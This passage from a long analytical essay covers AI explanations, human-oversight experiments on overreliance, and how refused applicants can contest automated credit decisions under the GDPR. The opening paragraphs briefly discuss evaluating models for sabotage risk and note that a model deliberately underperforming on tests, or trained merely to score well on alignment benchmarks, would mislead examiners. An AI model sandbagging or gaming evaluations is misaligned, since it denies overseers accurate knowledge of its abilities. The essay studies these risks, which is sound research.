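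This reasoning lets an examiner certify a model without knowing its motives, as long as the model can't carry out a catastrophic plan. But the conclusion holds only until a more capable model arrives, and it depends on showing that the current model lacks an ability. Barez and colleagues say output tests can't settle that, and a model that underperforms on purpose would make the tests even more misleading.

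Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not search the models for flaws themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Anthropic had supplied other materials as well as the unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

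Better access would not have given the reviewers an agreed way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. The contrasting-belief experiment addresses that question directly, and a developer could run it on each new model before release. Outside examiners would need the developer to train the copies or let them do it themselves.

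## Experiments with people who supervise AI

A person has to decide how to act on what an audit or explanation method finds, and experiments can measure how well people do this. In the standard design, some participants make a series of decisions alone, others also see an AI system's advice, and others see the advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people follow good advice and how often they reject bad advice. Following incorrect AI advice is called overreliance.

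Many researchers score participants on "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this score partly measures luck. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the model predicts that neither will default. If one repays and the other doesn't, the score counts trusting the model as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. Fok and Weld would rather judge participants by whether they defer to the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right.

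Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal for oversight: synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

### Why accurate advice may not improve decisions

Suppose the lender's back-office employee judges 100 files in an experiment where the researchers know who repaid. Alone, he gets 60 right, and the model gets 80. They agree on 60 files and are both right about 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40. Because every decision is yes or no, exactly one of them is right about each of these files, the model in 30 cases and the employee in 10.

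| What the employee does when they disagree | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps his own answer | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| Always follows the model | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| Follows it in 10 of the 30 cases where it is right, and in all 10 where it is wrong | 50 + 10 + 0 = 60 |
| Follows it in 28 of the 30 cases where it is right, and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong | 50 + 28 + 6 = 84 |

In the third row he takes the model's advice in half of their disagreements and gains nothing, although the model is much more accurate than he is. An explanation that only makes him trust the model more could raise his score from 60 to 80 and look like a success, but the lender would get 80 from the model alone. To reach 84, he has to recognise some of the model's mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues analyse this relation between reliance and accuracy in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior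 and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

In the hotel-review experiment that Buijsman uses against London and others, accurate advice did fail to help. The experiment, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), had 200 participants judge whether reviews were deceptive, with a bonus for each correct answer. Buijsman attributes the lack of improvement to stubbornness, because people kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI.

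Stubbornness can't fully explain why the AI's advice didn't make people more accurate. If they had given way in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen from 55.5% to about 64%, which is 28% of the way to the AI's 86%, but they scored 53.9%. Either they were more likely to give way when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw.

### Trials with language models

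A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who can't easily check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

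| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But in their data, full reasoning made people accept many more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones. They also recommend showing arguments for and against, which is sensible, but the advantage they found was only seven percentage points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that difference amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be chance.

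Their participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, with 83.0% of ratings favourable, although a different model had written it after the answer was produced. The full reasoning got 56.5%. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Asking overseers whether they feel they understand a system is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation works.

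Other recent trials also found that explanations do little to help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations hardly changed people's accuracy but made them rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned to separate the cases where the AI was wrong, so that last finding is weaker evidence.

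Material that people could check did help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, published in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when the answer cited sources, or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the AI may have looked at the evidence more often.

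*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that good decisions depend on people knowing when to rely on an AI system and when to override it, as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose people keep 90% of a model's right answers and correct half of its wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, they raise the share of right answers to 78% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), but if it is right 90% of the time, they lower the share to 86%. The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 83%. As models improve, people have to get better at spotting errors just to avoid making the results worse.

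### Warnings, accuracy figures and feedback

Telling people how accurate a model is has a surprisingly small effect on how often they agree with it, so it may not be a substitute for an explanation. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), which Buijsman describes, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while people who were told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time.

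According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a trial of three measures such as warnings found that all of them could reduce overreliance on language models, but that they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted how much they relied on a language model when they learned after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, the model's advice changed the minds of 89% of people who had little confidence in their own initial answer and 44% of those who were confident. So an overseer can learn how much to rely on a model from a record of its right and wrong outputs, without an explanation of what caused them.

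### Experiments with professionals

Doctors know far more about their task than crowd workers do, which should help them notice a bad explanation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they got 73.0% of diagnoses right. An ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw a map of the X-ray areas the model had relied on.

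Some clinicians instead saw a model with a deliberate bias, for example one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, but most clinicians apparently did not use this clue to the fault.

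Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for a series of patients. An AI system's suggestions influenced their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions. The experiment did not measure whether the doses were right, so it can't show whether the doctors were wise to ignore the explanations.

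More accurate advice can make professionals careless. Buijsman reports a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, because they spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material. More experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate system but worse with the more accurate one.

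*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that people who trust a system set aside questions about its reliability, but using an explanation well requires asking them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes explanations will make overseers both trusting and watchful.

A brief training session may not prevent carelessness either. In a trial with 758 management consultants, which Buijsman also describes, some used GPT-4 on a business problem it handled badly. Their answers were 16% worse than those of consultants working without AI if they had no training, and 29% worse if they had taken a short course on using GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, and current ones might well handle the problem better, but the danger that people copy an answer with less thought remains.

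The most thorough summary of such experiments is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better when people were stronger at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference. Most of the experiments used older and weaker systems than today's. If the pattern holds as AI gets stronger, human checkers will improve fewer decisions.

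### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

The clearest positive result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), in which crowd workers were asked which of four exits a maze led to. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path to that exit highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

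In the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the highlighted path followed wrong suggestions less often. In smaller mazes, seeing the path made no measurable difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this is because people check an answer when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves, and a small maze is easy to solve anyway.

They then gave the same path as a list of directions, such as left, up, right. The list contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and overreliance was no lower than when people saw no path. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong suggestions each. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of overreliance could still be about 7%, and possibly higher, because one person's three answers are not independent.

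These experiments didn't use a real AI system. The researchers chose the suggestions and drew the paths, so nobody could have learned from the paths what caused a model's output. The paths helped because anyone can see when a path goes through a wall.

This fits Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation improves a single decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. They compared 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies with this theory in mind. In five tests, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, for example by quoting a passage from a trusted source that states where Einstein was born. In all five, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The explanations in the other 24 did not allow verification, and only three of those tests showed the same gain. In those three, people also gained when they saw only the AI's answer and its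 confidence.

The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations, which could have affected how they classified borderline cases. The maze experiments are better evidence because they kept the task the same and changed only how hard the explanation was to check.

If people can verify answers, even a very bad system can be useful. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery labels 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, Avery can accept those answers and label the remaining 90% of images alone. This raises Avery's accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

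Some answers are only partly checkable. A path through a wall shows that the AI's route fails, but not which exit is right. Fok and Weld expect that to find the nearest of three exits, people would need the shortest path to each, and a path to just one would hardly help.

### Whether the explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A justification is enough when people can check the answer, as with a computer-checked proof. Fok and Weld don't extend this conclusion to debugging or audits, where a faithful account of the model may well be useful.

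Their argument works less well for the lender. No explanation lets the employee verify that an applicant will default, because the outcome isn't known yet. But an explanation can still reveal a flaw in how the model reached its prediction. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. They think finding such flaws seldom improves decisions, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects its answer may turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

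An employee who knows that the applicant's neighbourhood has recovered can correct her score if he can see from an explanation how much the postcode flag lowered it. The explanation must be faithful, because if it listed the flag as a cause when the flag had played no part, he would be correcting for an effect that never happened. So faithfulness matters when a person uses an explanation to adjust an answer they can't check, but it can be ignored when they can check the answer itself.

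### Making people think before they accept an answer

Two other studies that Buijsman counts in favour of explanations also involve answers that people could check. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much when its accuracy dropped. The people who relied on it most at the start did worst overall. Explanations reduced reliance in this study, whereas they increased it in most of the language-model trials. One possible reason is that people could follow the solution to a puzzle and see whether it worked.

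Buijsman also cites de Jong and colleagues (2025), who reduced overreliance and improved performance with explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check. However, de Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that the design pushed people to think for themselves, which they did when they felt capable of it, but they tended to rely on the AI when the task seemed too hard. This is a serious limitation, since people most need help with tasks they can't do alone.

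*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people engage with explanations, in an experiment with 199 participants. Taken together, the three reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that chose its tools by staff preference would probably choose less effective ones.

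### Poor explanations or a poor idea

Buijsman replies to the negative results by arguing that the explanations in these experiments never gave people an understanding of the system. The tests of attribution methods described earlier support him, since many of those methods give a misleading picture of the model. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) mention other reasons explanations can fail, such as being too complex or overloading readers.

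But bad explanation methods can't be the only problem. Fok and Weld cite experiments with models simple enough to read, whose explanations are accurate by design. People made no better decisions with these explanations than with approximate explanations of opaque models. The maze study Buijsman cites in his favour doesn't support his case either, because participants learned nothing about any model.

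Researchers could directly test Buijsman's claim that understanding improves this kind of oversight. They could train some participants until they reliably predict a model's output on new cases, and then compare their decisions with those of people who know only how accurate the model is. If the trained group caught no more errors, Buijsman would have to give up the claim. If it caught many more, the failures so far would be better evidence that the explanations were inadequate than that understanding doesn't help.

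### What short experiments leave unknown

Most participants in these studies are crowd workers who spend less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a session took about 20 minutes and a wrong judgment cost 25 cents. People who face real consequences might check more carefully. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a correctly solved maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure from bonuses and penalties in a hotel-review task could improve or worsen people's use of advice. High stakes therefore don't guarantee that a loan officer or a doctor will do well.

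Participants in experiments also see errors far more often than they would with a good system. In the hardest mazes, three of the 15 suggestions were wrong. An overseer of a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would have to review about 3,000 cases to see three errors, and a short session can't show whether they would still be paying attention by then. The recruiters put in less effort when their system was better, which suggests that many overseers would stop paying attention.

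On the other hand, people who use one system for months could learn its weaknesses if they see its mistakes, as photographers learn from badly exposed pictures that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow. But a loan officer never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid, so he may learn little about the model's wrongful refusals even after years of experience.

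## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A loan officer rarely finds out about a wrongful refusal, so the refused applicant is often the only person with a reason to look for one. The information she needs depends on whether she wants the lender to overturn its decision or only wants to improve her chances next time.

### Contesting a decision and asking for recourse

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision in future. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that it would approve her loan if she cut her debts to 14,000 euros. This advice assumes that the refusal was correct. If she contests the refusal, she claims that she should have got the loan without changing anything. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether she would repay.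 Good recourse changes the decision by turning someone who would default into someone who would repay, whereas a successful contest changes only the decision, because she would have repaid anyway.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that contesting a decision is adversarial, since a lender may lose trust or face legal claims if an applicant finds a mistake. They also distinguish contesting a decision from justifying the use of a model as a whole, where developers have to show that the model is reliable and laypeople can leave the checking to experts. In a contest, the applicant has to find the error.

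An explanation that helps with recourse may be useless for contesting a decision. Recourse depends on inputs that people can change, such as debts, while grounds for contesting often involve ones they can't, such as age or ethnicity. The advice to cut her debts could help the applicant plan, but she would learn nothing from it about the postcode flag.

### The moral case for a right to explanation

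In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need this ability most when they can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them.

Vredenburgh considers the objection that people need only evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with the score. They would have needed the employer's reasons for treating the test as relevant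 in order to dispute them.

Her right to explanation is therefore mostly a right to justifications, although the decision-maker has to justify the rule it actually applies. She does not ask for the causal history of each decision. The causal explanations she includes are about society, such as what generally makes people more likely to repay a loan. She also accepts a simple description of a complex model's rules, even if it is only approximately true. This makes explanations easier to provide, but the description may be wrong about the person contesting the decision. If the lender said only that it weighs income against debt, the applicant still wouldn't know about the flag.

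Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues from legitimacy instead. He argues that people with power must use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it, and that citizens must be able to tell whether they do. In his example, a town's computer secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of them. If one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether she has any authority, so Lazar thinks she has none. A justification for picking up litter wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show who may give the order.

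This is a good argument against relying on justifications alone, but it helps a refused applicant less than it seems to. Lazar thinks institutions owe explanations first to the political community, and that they can often meet this duty by explaining the decision system as a whole. He doesn't think they need to explain in detail how complex models work. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which builds on his work, also treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy without requiring a mechanical account of every output.

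Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, comes closer to demanding causal explanations. He worries that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals, which requires knowing what would change the outcome. But that knowledge supports recourse more directly than it supports contesting the decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue instead that decision-makers who use automated systems sometimes violate a duty to give proper consideration to the people affected.

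### Critics of the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. Doing so could show that the lender refuses too many people in flagged postcodes, but it would not help the applicant overturn her own refusal.

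*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) accepts that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but argues that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who never get an explanation are unlikely to find out that they needed one. The effort an explanation takes matters too, and the lender can rerun one file without the postcode flag with almost no effort.

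Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. *Explanation and agency* (2022) avoids this objection by defending a general right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we don't understand, whether a person or a machine makes them.

Grote and Paulo (2025), whose argument Huang and Grote summarise, doubt that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. They would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe, as happens with medicines. That is sensible for certifying a system, but it gives a wrongly refused applicant no way to challenge the refusal. Vredenburgh addresses the same problem by proposing free expert help, much like the caseworkers welfare claimants have. If laypeople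 can't use explanations without help, that is at least as good a reason to help them as to deny them a right to explanation.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a person would have to prove for a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. The applicant could then claim any of four kinds of error:

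| Level | What it would mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid the loan |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details give her a chance of repaying above 90% |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about someone with nearly the same details |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The lender's estimate is wrong for someone with nearly the same details, though the decision may be right |

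The first two can differ. Suppose 85 of every 100 people with her details would repay. A lender whose rule is to refuse all 100 follows that rule correctly but is wrong about 85 of them. She usually can't prove that she is one of the 85, so she has a more realistic chance of showing that the lender misjudged what her details support. The bottom two levels don't give her enough to overturn the refusal, because the error may concern somebody else.

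### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, trained on German credit records, that refused one applicant but would have approved the same person for a slightly larger loan (1,382 instead of 1,344). If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but it may be wrong to approve the larger loan rather than to refuse the smaller one.

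The tree was right about only 68% of test cases. Approving everybody would have been right more often, since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks. The odd result is a good reason not to use this tree at all, but it doesn't prove that this applicant deserved a loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this limit remains even if the intuition is sound. Their counterexamples use a toy model that should approve anyone with at least a 0.5 chance of repaying. The model's estimate is twice the true chance up to a true chance of 0.5, then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the true chance rises further. Someone with a true chance of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. If the first person complains that a nearly identical applicant got a loan, the mistake they have found is the other person's approval.

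The same model gives someone with a 0.6 true chance of repaying an estimate of 0.8. LIME's simplified formula would correctly show that the estimate falls as the true chance rises. That relationship is backwards, and if the formula fits well enough, this proves that some of the model's estimates are wrong. But the model still correctly approves everyone with a true chance between 0.5 and 0.7.

They prove a similar result for anchors, conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision in similar cases. Suppose a flagged postcode and high debts are enough for the model to refuse a loan, while an income of at least twice one's debts really is enough for approval. The model must then be wrong about people who meet both conditions. The applicant meets both, since she earns 40,000 euros and owes 20,000, so her refusal would be wrong. But she could have shown this from her income and debts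 alone, without any explanation of the model. It would be harder to persuade the lender that her condition for approval is sound.

These theorems are about what it takes to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard: the information need only show a serious possibility of error, which should trigger a review. An explanation that clashes with a sound intuition could often meet that standard, so the theorems don't show that explanations are useless to someone who wants a person to review their case.

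### Incorrect data

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can overturn a decision. The simplest is evidence of a mistake in the person's data. If the applicant can prove that her true debt is 10,000 euros, D becomes 1 and her score becomes 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, which overturns the refusal.

The theorem behind this assumes that the model would decide correctly if it had the right data. The applicant doesn't have to believe that, because the lender can hardly deny it while using the model. She needs to see her file and find out what the model decides with the corrected figure, but not why it gives either answer. She needs the second result because a smaller correction might not have changed the decision.

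### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity is the situation in which equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. It arises because the data don't settle every choice that developers make, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If she deserves the loan, the 70 that refuse her are wrong, and if she doesn't, the 30 that approve her are wrong. The estimated chance that a model from this process gets her case wrong is therefore at least

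min(30/100, 70/100) = 0.30

The theorem assumes her recorded details are correct. It also assumes that the lender's model and the 100 others are random draws from the same selection process, with no good reason to think the lender's model is better than the rest. The 0.30 is an estimate from 100 models, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

The theorem doesn't establish a 30% chance that her refusal is wrong. If she doesn't deserve the loan, the refusal is right and the models that approved her are wrong. The bound would also be 0.30 if 70 models approved her and only 30 refused, although her complaint would then be much stronger. The bound can never exceed 0.50, because the formula takes the smaller share. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore go too far when they list predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can be enough to overturn a decision.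 Predictive multiplicity is a good reason to review the case, and the lender should tell her both the bound and how many models approved her.

A count of models can show that an arbitrary choice in training caused the refusal if the models differ only in that choice, even though it doesn't explain how any of them works. Lazar also wants explanations to reveal whether engineers chose arbitrarily among models that would treat particular people very differently.

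### Evidence the model did not consider

Freiesleben and colleagues call the remaining kind overruling evidence, which consists of facts outside the model's inputs that would change the decision. A student accused of cheating might show drafts and a version history that the detection software never saw. The applicant might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years. She has to explain why this matters, because the lender probably has no model that includes it.

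In support, Freiesleben and colleagues present a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the predictions make the best possible use of it. The theorem as stated holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose the lender's threshold is 90% and, judging by their files, 100 applicants each have a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approves all of them, and about five default. Further evidence then divides them into 60 people with a 99% chance and 40 with an 89% chance. The lender now refuses the 40, about 36 of whom would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from about 5 to about 36.

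Weighting the errors repairs the theorem. A 90% threshold makes sense if approving a defaulter is nine times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. With that weighting, the total error falls from 45 to 41, so the lender was right to consider the evidence. But the result is still about the average over all applicants, and it assumes that the lender sees the same kind of evidence for each of them. In practice, people will mostly send evidence that helps them, so a lender should not reverse every refusal that comes with a good reference.

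### Which errors counterfactual explanations reveal

Huang and Grote examine how far counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. In Behm's case, the useful explanation would be that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the personality test. If that were false, he could hardly say that the test kept him from getting one. Even if it were true, he would have to show that his illness lowered his score but didn't affect his ability to do the job.

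A counterfactual can also reveal that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit someone. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to cause excess iron. He has to know all of this to use the explanation, which is a lot to expect of a patient.

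Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Aisha, another of their imagined cases, is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank told her what ratio she needed and she already met it, she would notice the error. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have brought approval, which could be equally true but would not reveal the error. It would be simpler to show her the recorded figures and ask whether they are right.

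Every decision has many true counterfactuals, and a decision-maker can choose the ones that suit it. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an improper input, even if a smaller change to another input would also have changed the decision. Finding such a counterfactual can take many attempts. A hiring model might still reject a woman from an ethnic minority if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, but accept her if both were. With ten yes-or-no inputs that might be improper, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

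### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to choose several changes to their inputs and see the model's output for each. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this, and call it what-if access. The refused applicant could correct her debt in one query and remove the postcode flag in another. Each query is an intervention on an input, so it gives her causal information about her own case. This works even if nobody understands the model's internal computations.

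People would still need to know what to ask. Behm may not have suspected that his illness had anything to do with the test. Huang and Grote therefore recommend caseworkers who know the model, have seen earlier decisions contested, and could suggest how to use a limited number of queries.

The number of queries has to be limited because they can leak private information or business secrets. Someone who guessed the form of the lender's formula and saw the scores could work out all its weights from four well-chosen queries. Applicants could also use what they learn to game the system, and Huang and Grote warn that people who are already privileged are likely to be better at this. The lender could also answer queries with a different model from the one that refused the applicant, so a reviewer would need to check that the model version and the original file match those used in the decision.

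Huang and Grote assume that the model makes the whole decision. If a back-office employee decides after seeing the model's score, the applicant can learn from a query what would have changed the score, but not whether a different score would have changed the employee's decision.

### Whether objections to the reasoning require an explanation

Leonelli considers a decision contestable when the affected person can examine the reasoning behind it and find a specific point to dispute. This requirement is too narrow to apply in general, because someone whose data were wrong or whose evidence was overlooked can win without knowing the reasoning. The requirement is much more convincing for the applicant who accepts every figure in her file but objects to the postcode flag. Neither default statistics nor a count of models that approve her would tell her that the flag affected the decision.

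She needs an explanation of the flag's effect, and she can get it by querying the model. A query runs the model itself, so it avoids Leonelli's objection that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. If she also wants to object to how the lender uses her postcode, a few more queries with different debts will show her that the flag doubles the weight of her debt.

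Sometimes people can contest a decision knowing only the general rule behind it. Australia's "Robodebt" system looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in a year, all of it in six months, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had no income and were entitled to the benefits they received. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their individual notices. This worked because the rule can be stated in one sentence, unlike the rules of a large neural network.

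Queries can't establish whether a postcode is a proper reason to refuse someone. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. If people with debts in flagged postcodes do default more often, the refusal may be correct by the lender's standard, and the applicant has to argue that the standard is wrong. To do that, she also needs the lender's justification for using the flag. Without it, she might spend her appeal arguing that her neighbourhood has recovered when the lender uses the flag for some other reason.

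## What courts and legislators require

The refused applicant's access to any of this information depends on where she lives. In the European Union, she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit.

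Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

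### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions without real human involvement, which gives lenders an obvious way to avoid it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, came before the Court of Justice of the EU after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. The German credit agency SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

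If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to OQ because it hadn't made a decision. The lender would have had that duty, but generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

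The Court didn't say how often a lender has to follow a score before this applies. The case also involved an outside agency, whereas our lender calculates its own scores, so the issue is whether the back-office employee's involvement is real. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, that involvement can't be a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

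The applicant can demand an explanation under Article 15 if the employee nearly always follows the score, but she may lose that right if he overrules it often enough, even though the score may still have caused her own application to be refused.

German law, as quoted in the judgment, would have helped her more directly because it prohibited credit scores based only on address data and required lenders to notify people before using their address in a score. However, the German court that referred the case seriously doubted whether this law was compatible with the GDPR.

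### The refused phone contract

The next case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it.

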